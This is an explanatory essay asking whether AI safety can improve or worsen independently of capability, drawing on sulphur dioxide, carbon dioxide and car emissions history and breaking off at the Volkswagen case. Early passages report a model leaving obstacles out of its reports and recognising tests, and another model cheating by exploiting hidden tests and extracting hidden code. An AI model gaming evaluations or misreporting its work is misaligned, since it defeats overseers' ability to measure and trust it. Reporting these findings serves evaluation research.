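# Whether AI safety can improve or worsen independently of AI capability

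## What it means for safety to separate from capability

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems become more capable each year, writing longer programs, solving harder mathematical problems and finishing more work without help. Their safety depends on other things, such as whether a stranger can persuade a model to help with a weapon and whether the model reports its own work accurately. Safety might rise with capability, because a system that understands its instructions better makes fewer mistakes, or fall, because a system that can do more can also do more damage. It might also depend on how much effort developers put into it and have little to do with capability.

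Economists who study pollution use the term *decoupling* when a harm stops rising and falling with the output that used to cause it. The term also works for AI if one states the direction, because safety can decouple from capability by improving or by worsening.

Whether safety separates from capability can't be answered with a plain yes or no, partly because "safety" covers many properties that need not change together. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the document reporting its tests of the model), quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment evaluations. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI also saw resistance to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give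 help its safeguards should block) decline, and adjusted what the model refuses.

### Terms

*Capability* is what a system can do at its best, such as find and repair a fault in an unfamiliar program. A *safety-relevant property* is a measurable feature of a system that affects the likelihood or severity of harm from it. One example is the share of jailbreak attempts that a model withstands.

*Propensity* is what a system tends to do when it has a choice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on software tasks. On one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The model needed capability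 to find such exploits, but using them when the rules of the task forbade it was a matter of propensity. The two are harder to separate in testing than in theory. METR's estimate of the model's capability depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated the cheating, and METR believes that the prompts in the test set-up can also influence the cheating rate.

A *dangerous capability* is an ability that itself enables serious harm, such as expert help with biological weapons. A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a system from giving harmful help. For example, developers may train the model to refuse, or have a second model monitor the conversation and cut it off. Safeguards generally don't remove the ability, but they make it harder to misuse. So harm can vary independently of capability even if dangerous capabilities always rise with general capability. A model with extensive knowledge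 of how to break into computers and a good safeguard may do less harm than a weaker model without one.

### Harm per use and total harm

Much confusion about decoupling disappears once one writes down a simple identity:

total harm = activity × harm per unit of activity

For a power station, activity is the electricity it generates and harm per unit is its *emission intensity*, say kilograms of sulphur dioxide per megawatt-hour. For AI it helps to split the second factor in two:

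total harm = number of tasks × incident rate × severity

Total harm is the number of tasks multiplied by the *incident rate* (harmful events per task) and the severity (average damage per event). For example, if a system performs a million tasks and causes one incident in every 10,000, with an average of $500 of damage each time, it causes 100 incidents and $50,000 of damage. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot be evidence for anything, but it helps identify which factor a claim is about.

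*Relative decoupling* means that harm per unit of activity falls while activity grows, though total harm may still rise. *Absolute decoupling* means that total harm falls while activity grows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that activity grows by 40% a year. If harm per unit falls by 30% a year, total harm changes by a factor of 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98, so it shrinks by 2% a year. If harm per unit falls by 20% a year, the factor is 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12, so total harm grows by 12% a year. Both cases are relative decoupling, but only the first is also absolute. After ten years, activity has grown about 29-fold in both cases, but total harm is 18% lower in the first and about three times its starting level in the second.

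When activity grows at a rate *g*, intensity must fall by more than *g*/(1 + *g*) for the total to fall, which at 40% growth is about 28.6% a year. If incidents per task dropped by only a fifth every year at that growth rate, the total number of incidents would roughly triple in a decade, so an engineer who reported an improvement and a regulator who reported a worsening could both be right.

Total harm also depends on how severe the incidents are. Suppose the incident rate falls by 30% a year, as in the good case, but the average incident becomes 10% worse each year because the systems have access to more. The yearly factor is then 1.4 × 0.7 × 1.1, or about 1.08, so total harm grows by about 8% a year. A safety measure that counts incidents without weighting them by severity would not reflect the 10% increase.

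The choice of unit matters as much. A "task" for an AI system may be a one-line answer or a week of programming. An older model might cause one incident per 1,000 tasks, each worth an hour of human labour, while a newer one causes five per 1,000 tasks worth 40 hours each. The newer model is then five times worse per task but eight times better per hour of work, with one incident in 8,000 hours against one in 1,000. Both rates are correct, so a comparison with cars or aircraft, whose incidents are usually counted by distance or by flight, requires deciding whether tasks or hours of work are the equivalent unit.

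Capability affects all three factors in the identity, so it does not appear as a separate term. A more capable model attracts more use, which raises the number of tasks. It may make fewer blunders per task, or it may attempt things at which a weaker model would have failed harmlessly. It can also do more damage when something goes wrong. A claim that safety has separated from capability is therefore about the incident rate, severity, or some property that affects them, and any one of these can improve while the total grows.

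### Correlation, trend and intervention

There are at least three ways to test whether safety and capability are separate, and writers often move from one to another without notice.

Researchers can test whether safety separates from capability in three ways. They can rank many models at a single time by capability and by some safety score, and check whether the rankings agree. They can follow both quantities over the years and see whether they rise or fall together. Or they can change one while holding the other fixed, as when a developer gives a model more safety training and checks that its skills haven't changed. These methods can give different results without contradicting each other. In the following invented example, each cell gives a model's capability score and then its safety score, with higher being better for both.

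| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 120 / 42 | 124 / 46 | 128 / 40 | 132 / 44 | 126 / 43 |
| 2025 | 135 / 57 | 139 / 61 | 143 / 55 | 147 / 59 | 141 / 58 |
| 2026 | 150 / 72 | 154 / 76 | 158 / 70 | 162 / 74 | 156 / 73 |

Within any one year, the correlation between capability and safety is exactly zero, so a buyer who picked the most capable model in 2025 would have learned nothing about its safety. But average capability and average safety both rise by 15 points each year. An analyst who pooled all twelve models would therefore find a correlation of about 0.92 and might conclude that making models more capable also makes them safer.

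That conclusion would go too far, because the table is compatible with two explanations. Perhaps every developer doubled its safety budget each year while capability happened to be rising. Or perhaps the more capable models really were easier to make safe, and policy differences between the four companies hid the effect in any single year. These explanations imply opposite outcomes if the budgets stopped growing.

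The reverse is also possible. More capable models might do better than less capable ones on a safety test every year, while the average score stays flat from year to year because attackers improve or testers replace old questions with harder ones. This makes trends in safety scores hard to interpret. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra matched its predecessor on most alignment evaluations, which looks like safety holding steady. Mowshowitz interprets the result as lost ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading and the challenge to grow over time. This is an expectation rather than a measurement, but a flat score alone cannot refute it.

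Only an intervention gives direct evidence about cause, and it needs the most careful definition. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) defines an *alignment burden* as the amount of a stated resource, such as safety-training data or computing power, that a stated method needs to bring a model of a given capability to a fixed safety target. Researchers can then compare the burden for small and large models. They can also measure how much capability the safety training removes, which an ordinary comparison of finished products does not show. Interventions can be run cheaply on small models, but the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

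The right test depends on the question. Correlating scores across models can show whether a safety benchmark measures anything that a capability benchmark does not. A government worried about total harm next year needs to know how harm is changing over time, whatever the cause. A company deciding how much to spend on safety training needs an experiment that measures the effect of that training.

### How fast capability is growing

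All of these tests need a number for capability, and a single benchmark will not supply it for long, because good models soon reach the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a way to place models and benchmarks on one common scale, and the research organisation Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the expected score is

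1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope governs how sharply a benchmark separates models near that point. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%; on WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available scores, which in June 2026 came from 41 benchmarks. (Other researchers take the first principal component of a table of scores for the same purpose.)

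Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its capability scale for convenience, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. This limits what decoupling from capability can mean. Sulphur emissions can be divided by megawatt-hours, but "incidents per point of capability" is not a meaningful ratio, because the denominator needs a true zero, as tasks and hours have. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 as its anchors, a rise from 150 to 173 would have been a rise from 50 to 73, and a 15% increase would have become a 46% increase. Comparisons with capability therefore have to use correlations and slopes.

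Epoch AI estimates, from data up to the start of September 2026, that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). Models without such reasoning advanced by 6 points a year. By late November the best score was 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page, which is 23 points above GPT-5, released in August 2025. GPT-5.2 ranked second of 151 models when it appeared in December 2025 and 44th of 242 less than a year later.

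METR uses a more tangible unit, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had too few long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) then used longer tasks in the 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra now manages tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

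The two measures roughly agree. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. Growth may since have sped up at some companies. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a METR report of 5 November 2026 estimated that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate deserves some caution because, as Globaia points out, it is subjective and covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

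There is also a dispute about what the curves measure. Both rest largely on tasks that a computer can mark, and in METR's November update, models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, capability in actual use is growing more slowly than the index, and a safety measure that seems to lag behind the index may be keeping up with the work people give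 these systems.

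## Sulphur dioxide and carbon dioxide from power stations

Coal is usually between 0.5% and 4% sulphur by weight. When a power station burns it, most of the sulphur leaves the chimney as sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. American power stations now emit about 96% less sulphur dioxide than in 1970, although the country generates nearly three times as much electricity. Their carbon dioxide emissions have fallen far less. Records of both gases go back decades, but nobody yet has such records for harm from AI.

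The table below combines emissions reported by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with electricity generation reported by the Energy Information Administration (EIA). Emissions for 1970 and 1990 come from an EPA table, *Sulfur Dioxide (SO2) National Totals*, and generation for 1970, 1990 and 2005 comes from the EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018). The 2005 emissions, about 10.2 million short tons, are the 15.7 million implied for 1990 by the EPA page *SO₂ Trends* (Clean Air Markets, 2016), minus the fall of just over 5.5 million reported in the *Acid Rain Program, 2005 Progress Report*. For the last two years, emissions come from *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly, 2026) and generation from *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (Peterson, 2026). Reilly's figures cover coal-fired plants, which produce nearly all the sector's sulphur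 dioxide.

| Year | Sulphur dioxide (million tonnes) | Generation (million MWh) | Kilograms per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 15.8 | 1,535 | 10.3 |
| 1990 | 14.4 | 3,038 | 4.8 |
| 2005 | 9.3 | 4,055 | 2.3 |
| 2024 | 0.54 | about 4,310 | 0.13 |
| 2025 | 0.64 | 4,430 | 0.14 |

The older figures are rough, and EPA's *National Air Pollutant Emission Trends, 1900* (2000) describes all its values as estimates with a large degree of uncertainty. EIA also began counting generation from independent and industrial plants in 1989, which makes the 1990 intensity look slightly too low compared with 1970. Both problems are small compared with a 70-fold fall.

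Emissions fell unevenly. Between 1970 and 1990, generation grew by about 3.5% a year, so emissions intensity had to fall by about 3.4% a year just to keep total emissions level. It fell by 3.8% a year, and total emissions ended 9% lower, which barely qualifies as absolute decoupling. From 1990 to 2005, total emissions fell by 36% while generation rose by a third, making this period the best example of emissions falling during growth. The steepest fall, 94%, came between 2005 and 2024, when generation grew by only 6% in total. This last period accounted for more than half of the tonnage cut since 1970.

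### How the sulphur came out

In 1970 Congress authorized EPA to set emission standards for new sources of common pollutants, and left the states to decide how to control existing ones. Many old plants therefore continued much as before. Coal-fired generation more than doubled between 1970 and 1990. Nuclear power, which emits no sulphur dioxide in operation, supplied about 37% of the growth in electricity over the same period, so part of the early fall in sulphur dioxide emitted per unit of electricity had little to do with cleaner coal.

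The main device for cleaning coal smoke is the *scrubber*, or flue-gas desulphurisation unit. In the common wet type, the flue gas rises through a tower while nozzles spray it with a slurry of ground limestone and water. The sulphur dioxide dissolves and reacts with the limestone, and air blown into the slurry completes the reaction:

CaCO₃ + SO₂ + ½O₂ + 2H₂O → CaSO₄·2H₂O + CO₂

The solid product is gypsum, which plants can sell for plasterboard or bury. The process also releases a molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of sulphur dioxide it removes, and the pumps and fans use some of the plant's electricity, so a scrubber slightly increases carbon dioxide emissions.

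Engineers understood the chemistry of scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas, long before power companies bought them. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) traced the technology through patents, research spending, conference records, interviews and operating data. Inventors filed few relevant patents until federal regulation arrived around 1970, and then filed many more. The paper concluded that regulation, and the expectation of it, did more to bring about inventions than public research money. The strictness of the regulation also mattered, because a plant could meet the first federal standard for new sources by burning low-sulphur coal. The 1979 standard required new plants to remove 70 to 90% of the sulphur whatever coal they burned, which in practice meant installing a scrubber.

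Much of the improvement came after companies started using scrubbers. The early ones clogged and broke down, and operators learned to control the chemistry. The capital cost of a standard new scrubber roughly halved over about 20 years, while the share of sulphur dioxide that a good new unit removed rose to 95% or more. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell doubt that emissions trading contributed much to this, because the wet scrubber was already a mature technology when Congress adopted trading in 1990. Patent counts are an imperfect measure of invention, and one technology in one country can't settle whether regulation generally comes first, but it fairly clearly did here.

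Sulphur dioxide emissions fell between 1985 and 1993, before the trading programme took effect. In *The Declining Trend in Sulfur Dioxide Emissions*, Ellerman and Montero (1998) attribute the fall mainly to cheaper rail freight rather than pollution policy. Congress had deregulated the railways in 1980, and competition lowered the cost of hauling low-sulphur coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest. Power stations there switched from dirtier local coal because the western coal had become better value.

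The trading programme, the Acid Rain Program, limited total sulphur dioxide emissions but let companies choose where to cut them. The government issued *allowances*, each a permit to emit one ton, and a plant had to surrender enough of them each year to cover its emissions. It could sell spare allowances or save them for later. Suppose one plant can remove a ton for $150 and another for $500. If the second pays the first $300 for an allowance, both save money and total emissions don't change. EPA reports nearly 100% compliance, which it attributes to rigorous monitoring, tracking of allowances and automatic penalties.

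The first phase began in 1995 and covered 263 generating units at 110 mostly coal-burning plants, according to EPA's *What is the cause of the large decrease in electric utility emissions*, which attributes the drop in emissions primarily to the programme. Utilities cut emissions from these units by about 40% in the first year, and emissions from all electric utilities fell by 19%. The total then rose by 11% over three years, before falling as the programme extended to most other plants in 2000. Ellerman and colleagues (2000), in *Markets for Clean Air*, estimated that scrubbers accounted for about 45% of the 1995 reduction and a switch to lower-sulphur coal for the other 55%. The railways therefore also made it cheaper for utilities to comply with the programme.

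How much the programme achieved is harder to say than official reports suggest. EPA's 2005 progress report credits it with cutting sulphur dioxide emissions by more than 5.5 million tons since 1990, but this figure is the difference between two years, so it includes any reduction that cheap western coal would have caused anyway. For nitrogen oxides, the same report instead compares emissions with the level expected without the programme. The original cap also cannot explain the later fall in sulphur dioxide, because by 2014 the plants in the programme were emitting 3.1 million tons, far below their limit of 8.95 million.

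EPA's *Progress Report* attributes most of the reduction since 2005 to a stricter rule, the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which targeted pollution that crosses state borders. A later rule on mercury and other toxic pollutants, with an initial deadline in 2015, led companies to install scrubbers or inject dry sorbents, both of which also remove sulphur dioxide. According to EIA figures reported by GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, coal plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell from 6.6 kilograms per megawatt-hour in 1997 to 1.1 in 2017.

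The other large cause was gas, which contains almost no sulphur. Hydraulic fracturing made gas cheap, and from 2010 to 2024 gas-fired generation more than doubled while coal-fired generation fell by 62%, according to EPA's *Power Plant Data Highlights* (2025). EPA's *Power Sector Evolution* attributes the fall in emissions to pollution controls, less coal, and more gas and renewables, but does not estimate how much each contributed. One can roughly divide the fall in proportion to the logarithms of the changes in coal generation and in emissions per unit of coal generation. By this method, lower emissions per unit account for about seven-eighths of the reduction between 2005 and 2010. From 2010 to 2024 they account for about 54%, and the decline in coal generation accounts for the other 46%. The method does not fully separate the two causes, because closing the dirtiest plants also lowers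 the average emissions per unit of the remaining coal power, and some owners closed plants because the rules would have made them buy scrubbers.

In 2025, however, sulphur dioxide from coal plants rose by 18%, while coal-fired generation rose by 13%. About three-quarters of the increase therefore came from burning more coal, and the rest from higher emissions per unit of electricity. Experts cited by Reilly attribute the rise partly to growing electricity demand, including from data centres. The federal government also forced some plants to stay open past their retirement dates. Amanda Levin of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, found that emissions grew disproportionately at 71 plants with presidential exemptions from stricter limits on toxic pollutants. EPA replied that those limits had little or nothing to do with sulphur dioxide, and called the focus on a single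 year misleading. One Texas plant blames a broken monitor for an apparent rise of some 12,500 tons, but without that rise the national increase would still be about 16%. Total emissions remain far below their level of a decade ago, but a scrubber removes only a percentage of the sulphur dioxide that passes through it, so emissions rise when plants run harder.

### Carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide from American power stations has also fallen. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *U.S. Emissions* reports that the sector's emissions fell by 41% from 2005 to 2024, and attributes this to flat demand, renewable energy and the shift from coal to gas. EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026) gives the sector's emissions as 1,427 million tonnes in 2024 and 1,485 million in 2025. Together these figures imply that emissions per megawatt-hour fell from about 600 kilograms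 in 2005 to about 335 in 2025. This is absolute decoupling too, since generation rose by 9% over the same period. But carbon dioxide fell less than sulphur dioxide between 2010 and 2024, by 36% compared with 88%.

Much of the gap arises because sulphur is an impurity in coal, while carbon is the fuel. A tonne of coal with 2% sulphur and 65% carbon yields about 40 kilograms of sulphur dioxide and 2,400 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Power stations can switch to low-sulphur coal, but there is no low-carbon coal. Switching to gas removes nearly all the sulphur dioxide, but gas still emits about half as much carbon dioxide as coal per unit of energy, according to EIA's *Per capita energy-related CO2 emissions decreased in every state* (2025).

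Engineers can wash carbon dioxide out of flue gas in a tower much like a scrubber's, usually with solvents called amines. A scrubber's limestone is cheap enough to use once, but amines have to be reused, so the plant must heat them to drive off the gas. It must then compress the carbon dioxide, pipe it away and store it underground. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in its special report *Carbon Dioxide Capture and Storage* (2005), estimated that a pulverised-coal plant with capture and storage needs 24 to 40% more energy for the same output. Engineers might reduce this extra energy use, as they did with scrubbers, but companies had little reason to build the expensive early units from which they could have learned. Several American states cap carbon dioxide from power stations, but no national cap has taken effect.

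Countries have less incentive to cap carbon dioxide than sulphur dioxide because of where each gas does its harm. Most sulphur dioxide does its damage within the region downwind, so a country that pays for scrubbers gets most of the cleaner air. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a country that cuts its emissions bears the full cost for a small share of the benefit.

Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to 38.4 billion in 2025. World economic output grew faster, to more than two and a half times its 1990 level, so emissions per dollar of output fell by more than a third. This is called relative decoupling. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions*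 (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, so emissions may not fall at all.

The projected 1.9% drop in oil emissions is probably a short-term response to the energy shock from the conflict in Iran, so it would be rash to call this the turning point. The Global Carbon Project, which produces the estimate, credits solar power, wind power and electric vehicles with meeting two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, but finds this still too slow for a lasting decline. dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) reports that total emissions, including those from land use such as deforestation and peat fires, rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. It also quotes Julia Pongratz, a co-author, as saying that new methods of taking carbon dioxide out of the air offset about 30 minutes of fossil emissions in a year.

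Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020) reviewed 835 peer-reviewed articles on decoupling across the whole economy in *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use and GHG emissions*. They often found relative decoupling, in which greenhouse gas emissions grow more slowly than gross domestic product (GDP), but rarely found long-term absolute decoupling, in which emissions fall while GDP grows. Some industrialised countries had recently achieved absolute decoupling, though it was weaker when researchers counted the emissions from producing imports. They concluded that the observed rates of decoupling were too low to cut emissions deeply and quickly, and that countries would also need strictly enforced limits on total emissions and measures to reduce demand.

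Later studies have found more successes. Hausfather (2021), in *Absolute Decoupling of Economic Growth and Emissions in 32 Countries*, found that 32 countries had grown since 2005 while their emissions fell, even with imports included. Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is green growth happening?*, found absolute decoupling in 11 of 36 high-income countries between 2013 and 2019, but at the rates achieved, those 11 would on average need more than 220 years to cut their emissions by 95%. The two studies use different periods and samples, but both find that absolute decoupling occurs. Researchers still dispute whether it can happen fast enough. That depends on how quickly policy and technology change, which can't be inferred from past rates.

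### The environmental Kuznets curve

An optimist might reply that all these countries simply need to become richer. Grossman and Krueger (1991) gave this idea its empirical basis in *Environmental Impacts of a North American Free Trade Agreement*. They compared air pollution in cities around the world with national income per head. Sulphur dioxide concentrations rose with income in poor countries and fell with it in richer ones, with a peak at roughly $4,000 to $5,000 in 1985 dollars. Other economists named the hump the *environmental Kuznets curve*, after Simon Kuznets, who had proposed a similar path for inequality. (Some theorists have since built such a curve into models of growth and catastrophic risk.)

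A common version of the test fits the equation

ln *E* = *a* + *b* ln *y* + *c* (ln *y*)²

where *E* is emissions per head and *y* is income per head. If *b* is positive and *c* negative, emissions rise and then fall, with the turning point at *y* = e^(−*b*/2*c*). The equation describes a pattern and contains no mechanism. Richer people may demand clean air, governments may become better at enforcing rules, or dirty industries may move abroad. Grossman and Krueger themselves did not think the improvement automatic. In *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995) they judged that the strongest link between income and lower pollution ran through policy.

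Stern (2004), in *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, argued that the statistical evidence for the curve was weak. Income and emissions both trend over time, so a regression can fit well even when neither affects the other. The estimates also depend heavily on which countries are in the sample. For sulphur, Stern and Common (2001) found a turning point of around $9,000 per head for rich countries, but over $100,000 for the world as a whole, far above any income in the data. When they analysed year-to-year changes instead of levels, emissions rose with income at every income level, while other influences reduced them over time. Stern also pointed out that some developing countries adopt pollution standards soon after rich ones do, before reaching the supposed turning point.

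Comparing sulphur dioxide with carbon dioxide supports the same conclusion without a regression. The same American power stations emitted both gases, so national income was identical for both at every date, yet from 2005 to 2024 sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 94% and carbon dioxide emissions by 41%. Growth alone doesn't explain the timing either. Real income per head rose by about half between 1970 and 1990, while total sulphur dioxide emissions hardly changed. The large reductions came later, when the law limited emissions from old plants as well as new ones, and companies could meet the limits with a proven scrubber, cheap western coal or gas.

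## Car exhaust and rigged emission tests

Part of the fall in sulphur dioxide came from burning less coal, but less driving can't explain cleaner car exhaust. EPA's *Air Quality* summary reports that Americans drove 197% more miles in 2025 than in 1970, while total emissions of six common air pollutants fell by 78%. That total includes factories and power stations, so pollution per mile is a better measure of how car exhaust changed.

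A typical new car before any controls emitted nearly 13 grams of hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel), 3.6 grams of nitrogen oxides and 87 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, according to EPA's *Timeline of Major Accomplishments in Transportation, Air Pollution, and Climate Change*. EPA's *Accomplishments and Successes of Reducing Air Pollution from Transportation* describes new passenger vehicles as 98–99% cleaner than in the 1960s for most exhaust pollutants. In *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (2023), Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues collected official test results for nearly every new model sold from 1972 to 2020, along with older measurements, and found that emissions per mile of all three pollutants had fallen by more than 99%.

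When driving grows by 197%, emissions per mile must fall by more than 66% for total emissions to fall. Per-mile emissions of all three pollutants fell by well over 66%, but new vehicles emitted only 55% less carbon dioxide per mile in 2017 than in 1957.

Total pollution from vehicles fell more slowly than these figures for new cars suggest. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Estimated National Emissions of Nitrogen Oxides* shows that emissions from highway vehicles fell 56%, from 12.62 million short tons in 1970 to 5.56 million in 2007. By then the average limit for new cars was about 98% below the uncontrolled level. Heavy lorries and extra driving account for some of the difference. Legal Planet's *Cars, Smog, and EPA* points out that American standards limit pollution per mile but not the number of miles driven. Old cars also stay on the road for years, and Jacobsen and colleagues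 found that vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old produce most of each year's emissions.

### Targets set before the technology existed

In 1970 Congress required a 90% cut in emissions from new cars by 1975. The chronology *Milestones* gives the targets as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile by 1975, and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides by 1976. No manufacturer had a car ready for sale that could meet them. Engineers had known since 1959 that passing exhaust over a catalyst would clean it, but nobody had made this practical for ordinary cars. EPA calls such standards *technology-forcing* because they can require technology that has worked in limited settings but is not yet mass-produced. Lee Iacocca, an executive at Ford, claimed the standards could halt American car production.

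Production continued, but the deadlines slipped. The hydrocarbon target took effect with 1980 models and the carbon monoxide target with 1981 models. The original nitrogen oxide target did not become binding until the mid-1990s, nearly two decades late.

Manufacturers met the standards mainly with the *catalytic converter*, usually a ceramic honeycomb in the exhaust pipe with a thin coating of platinum, palladium or rhodium. The metals speed up reactions that turn the pollutants into less harmful gases, and the reactions leave the metals unchanged. Two of the main ones are:

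2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂

2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂

A catalytic converter needs spare oxygen to burn off carbon monoxide, but it removes nitrogen oxides poorly when there is a lot of oxygen. The first converters, in 1975, therefore dealt mainly with carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. By 1981 most new cars had a *three-way catalyst*, which removes all three pollutants, and an oxygen sensor and computer that kept the air-fuel mixture close to the ratio at which both reactions work.

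Converters also needed unleaded petrol. Refiners had long added lead compounds to stop engines knocking, but lead coats the catalyst and keeps exhaust gases from reaching it. Unleaded petrol went on sale for the new cars, and the EPA was already restricting lead because it was poisoning people. Lead levels in American air fell by 94% between 1980 and 1999.

The standards probably caused most of the fall in exhaust pollution. California's rules on carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons began with 1966 models, two years before the federal ones. Emissions of both fell in California in 1966 but not elsewhere until 1968, while nitrogen oxides, which no standard yet covered, rose slightly. Comparing cars from the same years under different rules gives better evidence than a trend does. From this and later comparisons, Jacobsen and colleagues estimate that standards caused 50 to 100% of the fall in emissions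 per mile.

The fall in US emissions also appears outside the official test for new cars. Jacobsen and colleagues examined about 12 million inspections of used cars in Colorado and found that emissions of each pollutant fell by roughly 90% between the 1982 and 2010 models, much as they had for new cars. Roadside sensors provided a further check. Manufacturers had a reason to keep cars clean after the sale, because the EPA oversees tests of cars several years old and can order recalls. New cars typically emitted about half the legal limit, which left a margin for wear.

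### European diesel cars

Diesel engines take in more air than they need to burn their fuel, which leaves too much oxygen in the exhaust for a three-way catalyst to remove nitrogen oxides. Diesel cars instead feed some exhaust back into the engine to cool combustion, inject a urea solution that reacts with the nitrogen oxides over a catalyst, or trap the nitrogen oxides and clear the trap with short bursts of extra fuel. These methods can increase soot, use more fuel or require the owner to refill a urea tank. A manufacturer can therefore save money, or please drivers, by using them no more than the test requires.

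For official approval, a technician drove the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. The fixed pattern made cars comparable but left out hills, hard acceleration, air conditioning and most weather. Franco, Posada Sánchez and colleagues (2014) argue in *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* that tighter limits combined with an outdated test encouraged manufacturers to design for the test conditions rather than for normal driving.

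The table compares the legal limits for nitrogen oxides with roadside measurements published by the campaign group Transport & Environment (2018). The measurements come from more than 700,000 readings taken between 2011 and 2017. "Euro" numbers refer to successive European emission standards, and the group gives a single range for Euro 2 to Euro 5 cars.

| Standard | Legal limit (mg/km) | Measured on the road (mg/km) | Road emissions divided by limit |
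|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 3 | 500 | 1,000–1,150 | 2.0–2.3 |
| Euro 4 | 250 | 1,000–1,150 | 4.0–4.6 |
| Euro 5 | 180 | 1,000–1,150 | 5.6–6.4 |
| Early Euro 6 | 80 | 450 | 5.6 |

From Euro 3 to Euro 5, the legal limit fell by 64%, but emissions on the road barely changed. By Euro 6, the limit was 84% lower than under Euro 3, but road emissions had fallen by only about 55 to 61%.

Roadside sensors measure a passing plume of exhaust, and Jacobsen and colleagues trust them more for the direction of a change than for its size. But other evidence is consistent with the sensor readings. Ligterink (2017), in *Real-world Vehicle Emissions*, reports that the limit fell fivefold from Euro 1 to Euro 5 while road emissions stayed roughly constant. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, reports average road emissions of 400–560 mg/km for early Euro 6 cars.

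One can write the problem as another identity:

emissions on the road = emissions on the test × (road emissions ÷ test emissions)

If we take the legal limit as a rough stand-in for the test result, diesel cars' nitrogen oxide emissions on the test fell to 36% of their starting level between Euro 3 and Euro 5, while the ratio of road emissions to test emissions rose about 2.8-fold. The two changes cancelled out, so people living beside busy roads were breathing in about as much nitrogen oxide from each passing diesel as before. A regulator who saw only the laboratory results would have reported that diesel cars had become much cleaner.

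### The Volkswagen case

American limits were stricter, and ICCT wanted to know how European diesels met them. It commissioned a study from West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested three diesel cars with portable instruments that sampled the exhaust as the cars drove. They used several routes typical of Californian driving, and took one car almost 4,000 kilometres, mostly on motorways between California and Washington State.

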